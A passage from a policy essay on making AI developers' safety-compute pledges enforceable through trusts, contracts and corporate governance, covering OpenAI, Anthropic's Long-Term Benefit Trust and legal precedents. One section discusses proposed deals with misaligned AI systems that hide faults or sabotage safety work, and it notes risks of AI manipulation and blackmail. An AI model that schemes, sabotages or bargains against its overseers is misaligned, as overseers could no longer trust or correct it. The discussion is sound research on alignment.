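Although the change was public, it did Anthropic little harm, as far as public ratings can show. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave the company the highest overall grade. This is weak evidence, since the index covers six areas and Anthropic might have scored higher with the pledge in place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the grades rest largely on public information and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, so they depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

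### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Governments have also withdrawn compute they had promised. In October 2023 the British government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, a machine able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. It was to cost about £800 million and serve public research in general rather than AI safety specifically. After the July 2024 election, the new Labour government shelved the project, along with £500 million for other AI computing, and said its predecessor had not funded these commitments. It revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

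The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building to house the machine. Like the partner in the two-stage game, it had contributed first. The cancellation and the sum were public, but this gave the university no way to keep the money in place. The government still held the funds, and the new ministers had not made the promise.

The revival suggests that political pressure and a continuing need for the machine can bring back a promise, but researchers still lost about ten months of progress towards the machine. In August 2024, they could not have known that the government would change its mind.

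### Promises made since

OpenAI's more recent promises mostly concern money or access to its models, not a reserved quantity of compute. On 19 February 2026 it said it would give $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the institute oversees project selection and an outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection. Once OpenAI has paid, it cannot easily redirect the funds to its own products, and the recipient can confirm whether the money arrived.

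At $2.50 per chip-hour, the $7.5 million would rent about 340 chips for a year, far fewer than the 10,000 in the reserve. Some projects may also receive access to computing resources, but a grant cannot replace everything a developer has. OpenAI acknowledged when announcing the grant that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and significant compute.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised far more. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to causes such as health research without saying when it would spend the money. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, granting $25 billion would take 25 years. The second pledge is easier to check because it has a deadline, and American nonprofits report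 their grants in public tax filings. The foundation's filing for 2024 shows $7.6 million in grants, so a rise to $1 billion should be easy to see. The filings would be much less useful for judging whether the grants served the foundation's mission.

Altman also promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI announced the first phase, with four organisations taking part, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the pilot much more restrictive than the original promise. OpenAI has still partly kept this promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI linked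 the programme to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

These assessors will work inside the company and publish findings. The tasks that ITPro describes concern the behaviour of models and the quality of safeguards, and none involves checking a compute pledge by counting how many chip-hours go to safety research.

### Six defects to repair

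OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had six defects, and the other promises share some of them. A developer that wanted people to rely on its 10,000-chip reserve would have to repair each one:

- The pledge had no defined quantity. The developer should state the chip model and the number of hours, or say what total a percentage refers to and when someone will calculate it. A fixed number of hours is easier to check, but it can shrink to a small share of a growing company's compute. In the table above, 20 million hours is 20 percent of the total in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth if the total doubles annually.
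- It had no schedule. The reserve should supply about 21.9 million chip-hours every quarter. A developer that may leave most of the delivery to the last year will owe the most just when it has the least future cooperation to lose.
- No outside party held the compute. OpenAI's managers could refuse a request for chips without anyone else's consent. A holder needs real control over who uses the chips, which an entry in the developer's budget does not provide.
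- Nobody outside the company measured it. Someone independent should receive the usage records and apply a written test of which jobs count as safety research. Employees' accounts are a poor substitute, especially if the employees can lose money by speaking.
- It had no enforcer. The senators could ask questions, but their letter gave them no power over the chips. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the attorney general's complaints concerned rogue AI agents and the company's safety culture. The terms of a reserve should name an enforcer who can sue over the compute itself.
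- OpenAI could dissolve the beneficiary. A reserve for researchers outside the company avoids this, provided that the developer does not also choose them. If the beneficiary is an internal team, the terms should say who inherits its claim when the team closes.

Fixing one defect in a pledge can leave the others just as damaging. The amount pledged to Edinburgh was published and its cancellation was public, but no outside party held the money or could enforce the pledge. The Alignment Project has outside administration and independent selection, but a single grant gives it no claim on OpenAI's money or chips the following year.

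## Putting compute into a trust

A trust could fix two of the defects in OpenAI's pledge. It would take the chips out of the developer's ownership and give someone outside the company the right to go to court over them. How well it does these things depends on the terms the developer accepts at the start.

### Setting up the trust

Suppose the developer puts its 10,000 chips in trust for five years. As the settlor, the party that supplies the property, it transfers legal ownership of the chips to a trustee, such as a trust company. The transfer documents should list the chips by serial number, because a court can protect trust property only if it can identify it. If the developer has borrowed against the chips, the lender also has to release its claim on them. The trustee needs the administrator passwords too, or the developer's engineers could keep reassigning the chips.

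A document called the trust deed states the trust's purpose and the trustee's powers. "AI safety research" would be too vague a purpose, as "safety compute" was in the earlier promise. A better deed would define which work qualifies, specify who chooses the projects, and forbid the developer from running its own products on the chips.

In common-law countries a trustee must follow the deed, act loyally, keep the trust's property apart from its own, manage it with care and keep accounts. A trustee that lends the chips to the developer for a product launch breaches these duties, and a court can make it repay the loss from its own money. But the duty of care can also conflict with holding a reserve made up only of chips, because a careful investor would not keep everything in one kind of equipment that loses value every year. The deed should therefore expressly allow the trustee to hold such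 a reserve.

The deed also has to specify who can replace the trustee. If the developer can dismiss one trustee and appoint another, it can keep doing so until one cooperates. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which took effect in August 2025, a trustee or enforcer may resign on 30 days' written notice if the deed provides for successors but doesn't mention resignation. A reserve could therefore lose its trustee or enforcer in a month, so it is safer to name a successor in advance.

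Finally, the deed specifies when the trust ends and who then receives the remaining assets. If the chips go back to the developer, it gains if the trust ends early, so it has a reason to argue that the trust's purpose has become impossible. Leaving the chips to an unrelated research charity removes this motive, but costs the developer whatever they are still worth.

### Why creditors and later managers cannot reach the chips

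The developer could instead keep the chips and sign a contract to reserve them. Ricks (2017), in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, explains why this is weaker. Contract law mostly lets people break an agreement if they pay for the damage. But people who put property into a trust, partnership or corporation give up their own title to it, so neither they nor their successors can take it back by paying. Ricks is writing about business partners who pool their property, but the point also applies to a developer that puts its chips in a trust. The developer would have no lawful way to seize them, even under a new chief executive, whereas a contract would only add to the penalty for seizing them.

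Creditors are the other threat. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that organizational law mainly provides asset partitioning, which sets aside a pool of property that only some creditors can claim. They show what would happen without it. Suppose the developer transfers its chips to a friendly company that promises by contract to look after them. The developer's creditors can no longer take the chips, but the friendly company's creditors can. To prevent this, the company would have to get a waiver from every current and future creditor.

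Trust law treats the trustee as two legal persons, one who owns its own property and one who owns the trust's, so if the trustee goes bankrupt, its personal creditors normally get nothing from the trust. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in countries without trust law, people who want a similar arrangement almost always choose a bank or another institution that is very unlikely to fail. A charitable trust is also protected from the creditors of its beneficiaries, so if a research group that uses the reserve goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take over its chip-hours.

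None of this protects the chips from the trust's own creditors. An electricity supplier with an unpaid bill, for example, can sue the trustee and may be able to collect from the trust's property.

The protection also fails if the developer has not given up control. When a settlor keeps the power to cancel a trust, American law generally lets the settlor's creditors reach the property, and the settlor's new managers can cancel the trust themselves. A court can also disregard a sham trust, one that the parties signed but never meant to follow. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that the law could reasonably treat property as still belonging to the person who gave it away if the new holder remains under that person's control. A developer would have trouble showing that it had given up its chips if its engineers still scheduled every job on them.

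A company close to failure cannot put its assets beyond its creditors' reach by giving them away. Federal bankruptcy law lets a court undo transfers from the previous two years if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. State laws often reach back four years. The developer would therefore be safer if it created the trust while it was financially healthy and received something of value for the chips, such as the research partner's $250 million contribution. A government could still undo even a sound trust by changing the law.

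### Charity, purpose trust or company

The developer can choose between several legal forms, the oldest of which is the charitable trust. AI safety research might well qualify as a charitable purpose, since Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) includes scientific and educational purposes. The research would have to benefit the public, which could be hard to show if most of it improved the developer's own models. The state's attorney general enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf.

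Delaware also allows trusts for noncharitable purposes, as long as the purpose is not impossible. This gives the drafters more freedom, which they can use to weaken the trust. The deed may give a named enforcer the exclusive right to sue. If the enforcer is a friend of the developer, nobody else may be able to object. Receiving chip-hours does not by itself make a researcher a beneficiary, unless the deed says otherwise. Someone with more than a general public interest in the purpose can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. A researcher halfway through a project on the chips might qualify, but the deed can also take away the right to ask the court.

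One working example is a trust that holds voting shares in Anthropic. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company and groups of its longer-term stockholders can enforce the trust.

A third option is to give the chips to a foundation or company whose charter limits what it may do with them. The organization owns the chips outright, and its directors run it. The directors or members can usually vote to change the charter, so the people it restrains can often help loosen its limits.

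| | Charitable trust | Delaware purpose trust | Foundation or company with a limited charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general; in Delaware, also the settlor or someone the settlor names | The enforcer, whose right to sue may be exclusive | Attorney general for a charity; directors and members or shareholders in some cases |
| Who can change the terms | Mainly a court | A court, or the parties to the trust if every enforcer consents in writing or does not object | Directors and members or shareholders; a charity may need official approval |
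| How long it can last | Indefinitely | Indefinitely for movable property such as chips | Until it dissolves |

Under the 2025 act, the parties to a purpose trust (the middle column) can modify it without going to court. A developer that had picked both the trustee and the enforcer might persuade them to rewrite the terms in private. The deed should therefore let someone independent of the developer choose the enforcer, and give the enforcer a budget for lawyers and auditors. The long life shown in the same column is specific to Delaware, since many other American states let a court enforce a purpose trust for only 21 years.

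### What the trust should own

So far the trust has owned chips. It could instead lease space in a data centre and install equipment there, or hold a contract under which an operator supplies computing hours. Each arrangement gives the trustee different rights, which matters when something goes wrong at the data centre. The table assumes American law and an operator that is not the trustee.

| | Trust owns the chips | Trust leases data-centre space | Trust holds a capacity contract |
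|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cuts the power | Chips stop, but the trustee can move them | Trustee can sue to restore service or arrange its own supply if the lease allows | Work stops, and the trustee can claim damages or credits |
| Operator goes bankrupt and rejects the contract | Chips stay the trust's property, though removing them may need the court's permission | Trustee can usually stay for the rest of the lease but may lose power and cooling services | Service ends, and the trust joins the queue of unsecured creditors |
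| Chips age | Trust pays for replacements | Trust can install new chips if the building can power and cool them | Operator pays, if the contract specifies performance rather than a chip model |

A bankrupt company in the United States can keep the contracts that help it and, with the court's approval, reject the rest. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other side can claim damages, but it usually collects only a fraction of them. Suppose the trust has prepaid for five years of capacity at $219 million a year, and the operator fails after two. The trust loses three years of service, worth $657 million. If creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, it gets back about $131 million, enough for a little over seven months of compute. Paying each quarter in arrears would avoid most of this loss, although the operator would probably charge more.

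A lease of space is safer because American bankruptcy law gives tenants special protection. If a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, the tenant may stay and deduct the cost of lost services from the rent. The deduction helps little if the lost service is cooling, which the hardware needs to run. Many data-centre agreements are written as licences to place equipment in a building, and a licensee may not have a tenant's rights.

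Owning the chips gives the trust the strongest claim to them in a bankruptcy, but the trustee still has to find somewhere else to run them. Finding a site with enough spare power for 10,000 chips may take months, and the researchers have no compute until then. If the developer is also the operator, transferring ownership does little to address the first of the four questions, who can physically take the asset. The trustee should place the chips with an unrelated operator or divide them among several.

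The trust could also hold money and buy capacity as needed. Cash is much easier to keep safe than hardware, and several operators could compete for the contract. The risk is that the price of compute rises. A fund large enough to rent 10,000 H100s at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour would have rented only about 7,200 at the price of $2.35 the following March.

### Money for electricity and new chips

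A trust that owned only chips would soon be unable to pay its bills. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 10,000 chips cost $300 million to buy and install, that hosting, electricity and repairs cost $50 million a year, and that the trust earns 4 percent on its savings. If the chips last all five years, the trust needs about $232 million in savings at the start to cover its bills. If it has to replace them once, after three years, it needs about $498 million. If the most pessimistic estimate is right and chips last one year, it needs about $1.3 billion, more than four times the price of the original chips.

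The developer has to hand over the money for these costs along with the hardware. If it only promised to pay them each year, it could end the reserve by missing a payment.

The trust could also raise the money by renting out part of the reserve. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it would have to rent out 23 percent of its chip-hours to cover the $50 million. To save another $100 million a year for new chips, it would have to rent out 68 percent, leaving researchers about 3,150 chips. The most likely customer would be an AI company, perhaps the developer itself. A trustee that depends on one customer for nearly all of its income may find it hard to refuse that customer's requests.

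### How the Barnes Foundation changed its founder's terms

A shortage of money is also the most common reason courts loosen a trust's terms. Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, left a collection of modern paintings to a foundation in Lower Merion, outside Philadelphia, under strict rules about where and how people could see them. The Barnes Foundation was a corporation bound by a charter, bylaws and a trust indenture. Before the largest change to its rules, a judge had already loosened them in the 1990s by letting it send 83 paintings on a world tour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

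In September 2002 the foundation's trustees asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to move the gallery to the centre of Philadelphia. Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* describes the offer behind the request: several charitable foundations would arrange a rescue worth more than $150 million if the gallery moved and its board grew from five members to fifteen. The trustees relied on the doctrines of deviation, which lets a court change a term that would otherwise defeat the trust's purpose, and *cy pres*, which lets it redirect a charitable gift to something close to what the donor intended.

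In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott allowed the larger board but wanted proof that moving was the "least drastic" way to save the foundation. He told the foundation to find out whether it could raise $50 million by selling land and art not on display in the gallery. After six days of hearings in September, he concluded that such sales would raise only about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), and in December he approved the move. He remarked that "nothing could surprise us", because the foundation had recently insisted that it would never ask to move.

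The people who objected to the Barnes Foundation's move had little power. Judge Ott let a group of students argue against it but denied them full standing, so they had no right to appeal. In 2011 he refused to reopen the case (Los Angeles Times, *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge*, 2011). He then ordered the objectors to repay $40,000 of the foundation's court costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

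Lawyers disagree about how unusual this was. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010), an estates lawyer thought the result unsurprising because Barnes had imposed unworkable conditions. The article adds that judges regularly replace restrictions that no longer make sense. Goldman openly wanted the gallery to move near his apartment, but he concluded that Pennsylvania courts were allowing changes more freely than they should under the rules they had adopted. He also thought the process was biased towards approval, because often nobody with standing opposes the request.

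A developer could make the same kind of offer to a compute trust. If the trust could not afford new chips, the developer might promise to supply them in return for half the computing hours, and the trustee could tell the court that the trust would otherwise close. To make this harder, the deed could rank the sacrifices in advance. The trustee would first reduce the number of chips, then merge with another research reserve, and only then ask to change the trust's purpose. Such clauses have some force in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery can modify or end a charitable or purpose trust unless the deed provides otherwise (Delaware Code, 2023).

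### The sale of Hershey

In the same month that the Barnes trustees filed their request, Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the trustee of a much richer charity from selling a company it controlled. The Hershey Trust Company held about three-quarters of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods on behalf of a school for poor children. In the summer of 2002 it tried to sell Hershey Foods so that the school's wealth would no longer depend on a single business. Attorney General Mike Fisher went to court, arguing that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and in September the trustee gave up and turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

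The case shows that a public enforcer can stop a very large transaction within weeks. An attorney general could likewise block the trustee of a compute reserve from selling the chips to the developer. But it was reasonable for a trustee to want to diversify the school's investments, and Fisher's argument concerned local jobs at least as much as the schoolchildren. He was also running for governor that autumn. An attorney general with similar priorities might prevent a trustee from moving chips to a cheaper site in another state, even if the move would give researchers more compute.

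A trust also cannot count on the attorney general to object. Fisher was attorney general when the Barnes trustees filed their petition. A 2009 documentary accused him of failing to stay neutral, and the objectors used it in their attempt to reopen the case. A privately appointed enforcer with money and technical knowledge would be a useful addition, provided the deed does not exclude the attorney general.

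### Beneficiaries who cannot sue

If safety research prevents a disaster, most of the people it helps may not have been born yet, and unborn people cannot object when somebody redirects the chips. Courts can appoint a representative for unborn beneficiaries of a family trust, and the attorney general represents the public in a charitable one. The 2012 text of the Delaware Code also lets a settlor designate people who are not yet born to enforce a charitable or purpose trust. A five-year reserve would have little use for this provision, but a permanent fund could use it to pass the enforcement role down through the generations.

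A similar problem arises in deals with AI systems. Some researchers want developers to be able to make deals with a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI would reveal its faults or stop sabotaging safety work in return for a later reward. Once it has revealed what it was hiding, the developer is tempted to withhold the reward, because giving it brings the developer little further benefit and the AI has no legal standing to demand it.

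Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes a foundation to hold the reward. The developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI system, and trustees would decide with the system how to spend it, within limits that rule out harm. They might buy computing power for it or give to a cause it favoured. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Under this arrangement, the system would have to rely mainly on the foundation and much less on the developer. Redwood Research concedes that binding the trustees by law might be difficult, because the legal system was not designed for AI clients, so it emphasises choosing trustees who care about the task.

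*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that came from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs contracts with several named people, who each publicly recommend that AI systems work for the developer. If the systems behave well, the developer must pay these people, and they can sue if it doesn't. Each of them separately promises to spend the money as the systems ask. This promise isn't legally binding, so the scheme depends on choosing people who will keep their word. One commenter suggested paying the money to an escrow agent, so that these people wouldn't be tempted to keep it.

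A Delaware purpose trust might be a middle course, since it needs no legal person as its beneficiary and gives an enforcer the right to sue. It is uncertain whether a court would accept "carrying out the wishes of this AI system" as a workable purpose. A drafter would have to say which copy or version of the system counts, and what the trustee should do if two copies ask for different things.

Replies to Nardo raised more basic objections. Stephen Fowler warned that an AI would find it easier to manipulate prominent researchers who felt indebted to it, and that this kind of bargaining could encourage blackmail. Mikhail Samin pointed out that the system may be unable to tell whether a contract exists or the developer has made it up as a test. Developers do run such tests, so the suspicion would be reasonable. A trust deed in a public register helps only if the system can consult the real register.

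It is also unclear whether payment would change what AI systems do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of lying to them. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did pay. But offering money had no more effect than offering the chance to take objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Rewarding confessions could even backfire if a system learned to misbehave so that it had something to confess.

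*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon, so that the deals don't depend on what people do years later. A trust would add legal fees to such a deal but little benefit. It is worth setting up when payment is due so late that the managers who promised it may have left.

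## Trusts that hold control of an AI company

Unlike a trust that owns chips, a trust that owns voting rights in an AI company doesn't have to pay for electricity or replace aging hardware. The company keeps its chips, and the trustees choose some or all of the directors, who supervise the managers who allocate the chips. Such a trust can also influence decisions that a deed covering 10,000 chips would not cover, such as whether to release a dangerous model. But the trustees can influence the software that schedules work on the chips only indirectly, through the directors and managers.

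Anthropic and OpenAI both work roughly like this. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

### Public benefit corporations

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

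The duty to balance these interests is weak. Only stockholders can sue over it, so a safety researcher who lost access to chips would have no claim. In a listed company, stockholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware courts also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it said that the corporate form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

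Companies can also reword their purposes. In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during its 2025 restructuring. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), thought this change mattered little because state attorneys general still required OpenAI to focus on safety.

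### How Anthropic's trustees get their power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust designed for five trustees. It holds Class T stock, a special class used mainly to elect and remove certain directors. Neither the trust nor its trustees have a financial stake in the company, so a trustee loses no money by supporting a cautious but expensive decision.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The lawyers see the short terms as a way to make trustees answer to one another. Short terms could also discourage a trustee from challenging management, since colleagues who want to avoid conflict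 can decline to renew the trustee's term.

The trust gained the power to elect Anthropic's directors in stages, first one of five, then two, then three. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The certificate set the final stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. One commenter pointed to reports that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust was probably entitled to elect a majority long before 2027.

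The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2024 that the trust had not replaced two trustees who had left, one of them the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two more of the original trustees had finished their terms by January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

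The Class T stock also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. For example, the certificate that Stein-Perlman read gave the trust five days to respond before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the votes. He would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

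These rights help trustees find out about a decision but do not let them veto it. To stop it, they have to work through the directors.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic built in ways to change the trust because the design was experimental. The trustees could amend it together with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and made the required supermajority grow with the trust's power.

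According to second-hand accounts, the supermajority was 75 percent until November 2025 and 85 percent afterwards. The earlier rule could apparently also be met by separate majorities of founders' and investors' stock. It excluded some shares from the count, including the trust's own. Anthropic has since created new classes of stock, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the current rule.

Stein-Perlman found that, under the old certificate, changing the provisions on the trust also required the support of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five that means four votes, so three directors chosen by the trust could block an amendment. But he could not rule out an easier route through the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. He had argued in an earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic had never shown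 that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and the certificate only slightly reassured him.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter consider the stockholders' power a strength. Fried calls it a "kill switch" and expects trustees who know about it to push for moderate changes and back down before investors revolt. The stockholders' power may well make the arrangement more stable, but it also limits what the trust can protect, because when compute is valuable enough to tempt managers to seize it, investors may side with the managers.

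### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. It now has seven directors, and the trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Five classes of stock divide the votes and the profits:

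| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

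Each of the seven co-founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can usually decide how to cast its 50.1 percent of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. They vote alongside the Class A stockholders to fill the three seats the trust does not control. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of these seats, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

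Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options and shares they may not own outright. At the offer price of $83, each holding would be worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal motive but does not remove it.

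Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the IPO changed who can operate the kill switch. Outside investors could not overrule the trust if the founders objected, which protects it from a fund that wants higher profits. But the trust would be more exposed in a dispute with the company's managers, who are most likely to want to redirect compute.

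The founders' extra votes can lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus. Class A stockholders would then fill the seats that the trust does not control. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, The Standard (2026) reports. A hostile buyer who won every contest at one annual meeting could replace only about a third of the directors.

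Losing the Class F share would not end the trust's rights. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. The Standard explains that even if that stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But directors would then have little more than the weak duty that applies to any public benefit corporation.

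### What happened when guardians used their power

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given people outside management the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When buying it in 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Like Anthropic's trustees, these directors chose their own successors.

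In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of holdings in the company, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months. Some of that fall had other causes, including an unpopular takeover bid in January 2022. Later in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever eventually spun off its ice cream businesses.

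Unilever defeated the independent directors without removing them, by giving away the rights they were trying to control. An AI company could similarly sell a customer several years of computing capacity before the company's trustees objected. New directors would then have to break the contract to recover the chips, or rent others.

OpenAI's directors had more formal power. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors reversed their decision within five days. The directors who had pressed the safety concerns lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company.

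Fried concludes that the directors damaged the cause they meant to protect. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. They gave the public and the company's staff little explanation, so a board that explained itself better might have succeeded. But an AI company also depends on a few skilled employees, who can leave with knowledge that no trust owns. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were both at OpenAI during the crisis and later founded AI companies without independent guardians.

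### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI completed a recapitalisation in October 2025 that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. It controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and remove every director, so a later sale of shares to investors would shrink its percentage without ending its control.

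The stake gives the Foundation a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust does not have, because the Foundation's ability to make grants depends heavily on the value of OpenAI's shares. If a new product would make those shares more valuable, the Foundation's directors could let OpenAI give it extra chips and sincerely believe they were serving humanity, since the gain could fund more health research.

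The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

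Nearly all the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. A director who approved a decision in one role would have to condemn it in the other. Fried thinks the current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but warns that the arrangement has to work with their successors too. He also suspects that if the structure made it hard to sell OpenAI's shares to the public, the company would ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms.

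Private lawsuits have not changed the arrangement so far. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit origins, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Former board members testified that Altman had misled them. Their testimony matters for any structure that relies on directors, because a board cannot correct a decision if the chief executive misleads it about what happened.

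### If managers move 10,000 chips to a product

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to move 10,000 chips from safety research to a popular product. The safety researchers would notice as soon as their jobs stopped running, but the board might not, because the chips' annual value of $219 million is about 0.3 percent of the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases that Anthropic must pay for within twelve months. Listed companies have to announce changes to their charters and boards, but not which team is using which chips.

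The trustees could ask how the company divides its compute, and their right to information looks broad enough to cover the question. But they would have to think of asking, and the company's staff would prepare the answer. The trust's duty to consult management helps trustees stay informed, as its lawyers intended, though it also means that they get much of their information from the people they are supposed to check. Safety researchers could alert the trustees directly if they had a protected way to do so.

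The trust cannot order the chips back or, as NDTV Profit notes, dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade the board. If the Amodeis and the third director outside the trust's control supported the move, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against it. If one of them did not, the chips would stay with the product team. The trustees could replace that director, but they would first need to find someone willing to join the board during a dispute.

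Nobody has published a deadline for any of this. If the trustees took three months to discover the change and three more to reverse it, the researchers would lose 43.8 million chip-hours, worth about $110 million. The founders' 50.1 percent would not directly settle the matter, since stockholders do not normally vote on how a company schedules its chips. But if Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the seven founders, who include chief compute officer Tom Brown, could try to rally employees against the trust.

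Replacing directors could also frighten investors, divide the staff and make it harder to recruit good directors. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so a fall in the share price would now cost many of them money immediately. Trustees might reasonably decide not to replace directors over 10,000 chips. Managers who expected that decision would have little to fear from taking the chips, and could take another 10,000 the next year.

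At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee might respond faster. It could demand the chips back on safety grounds, although the company might answer that allocating compute is ordinary management. The committee's clearest power is over releases. If the product needed a new model, the committee could delay the model's release until the researchers had enough compute to test it. It might be able to act within days rather than months, without anyone having to dismiss a director. The committee would have less leverage if the chips were going to a product already on sale.

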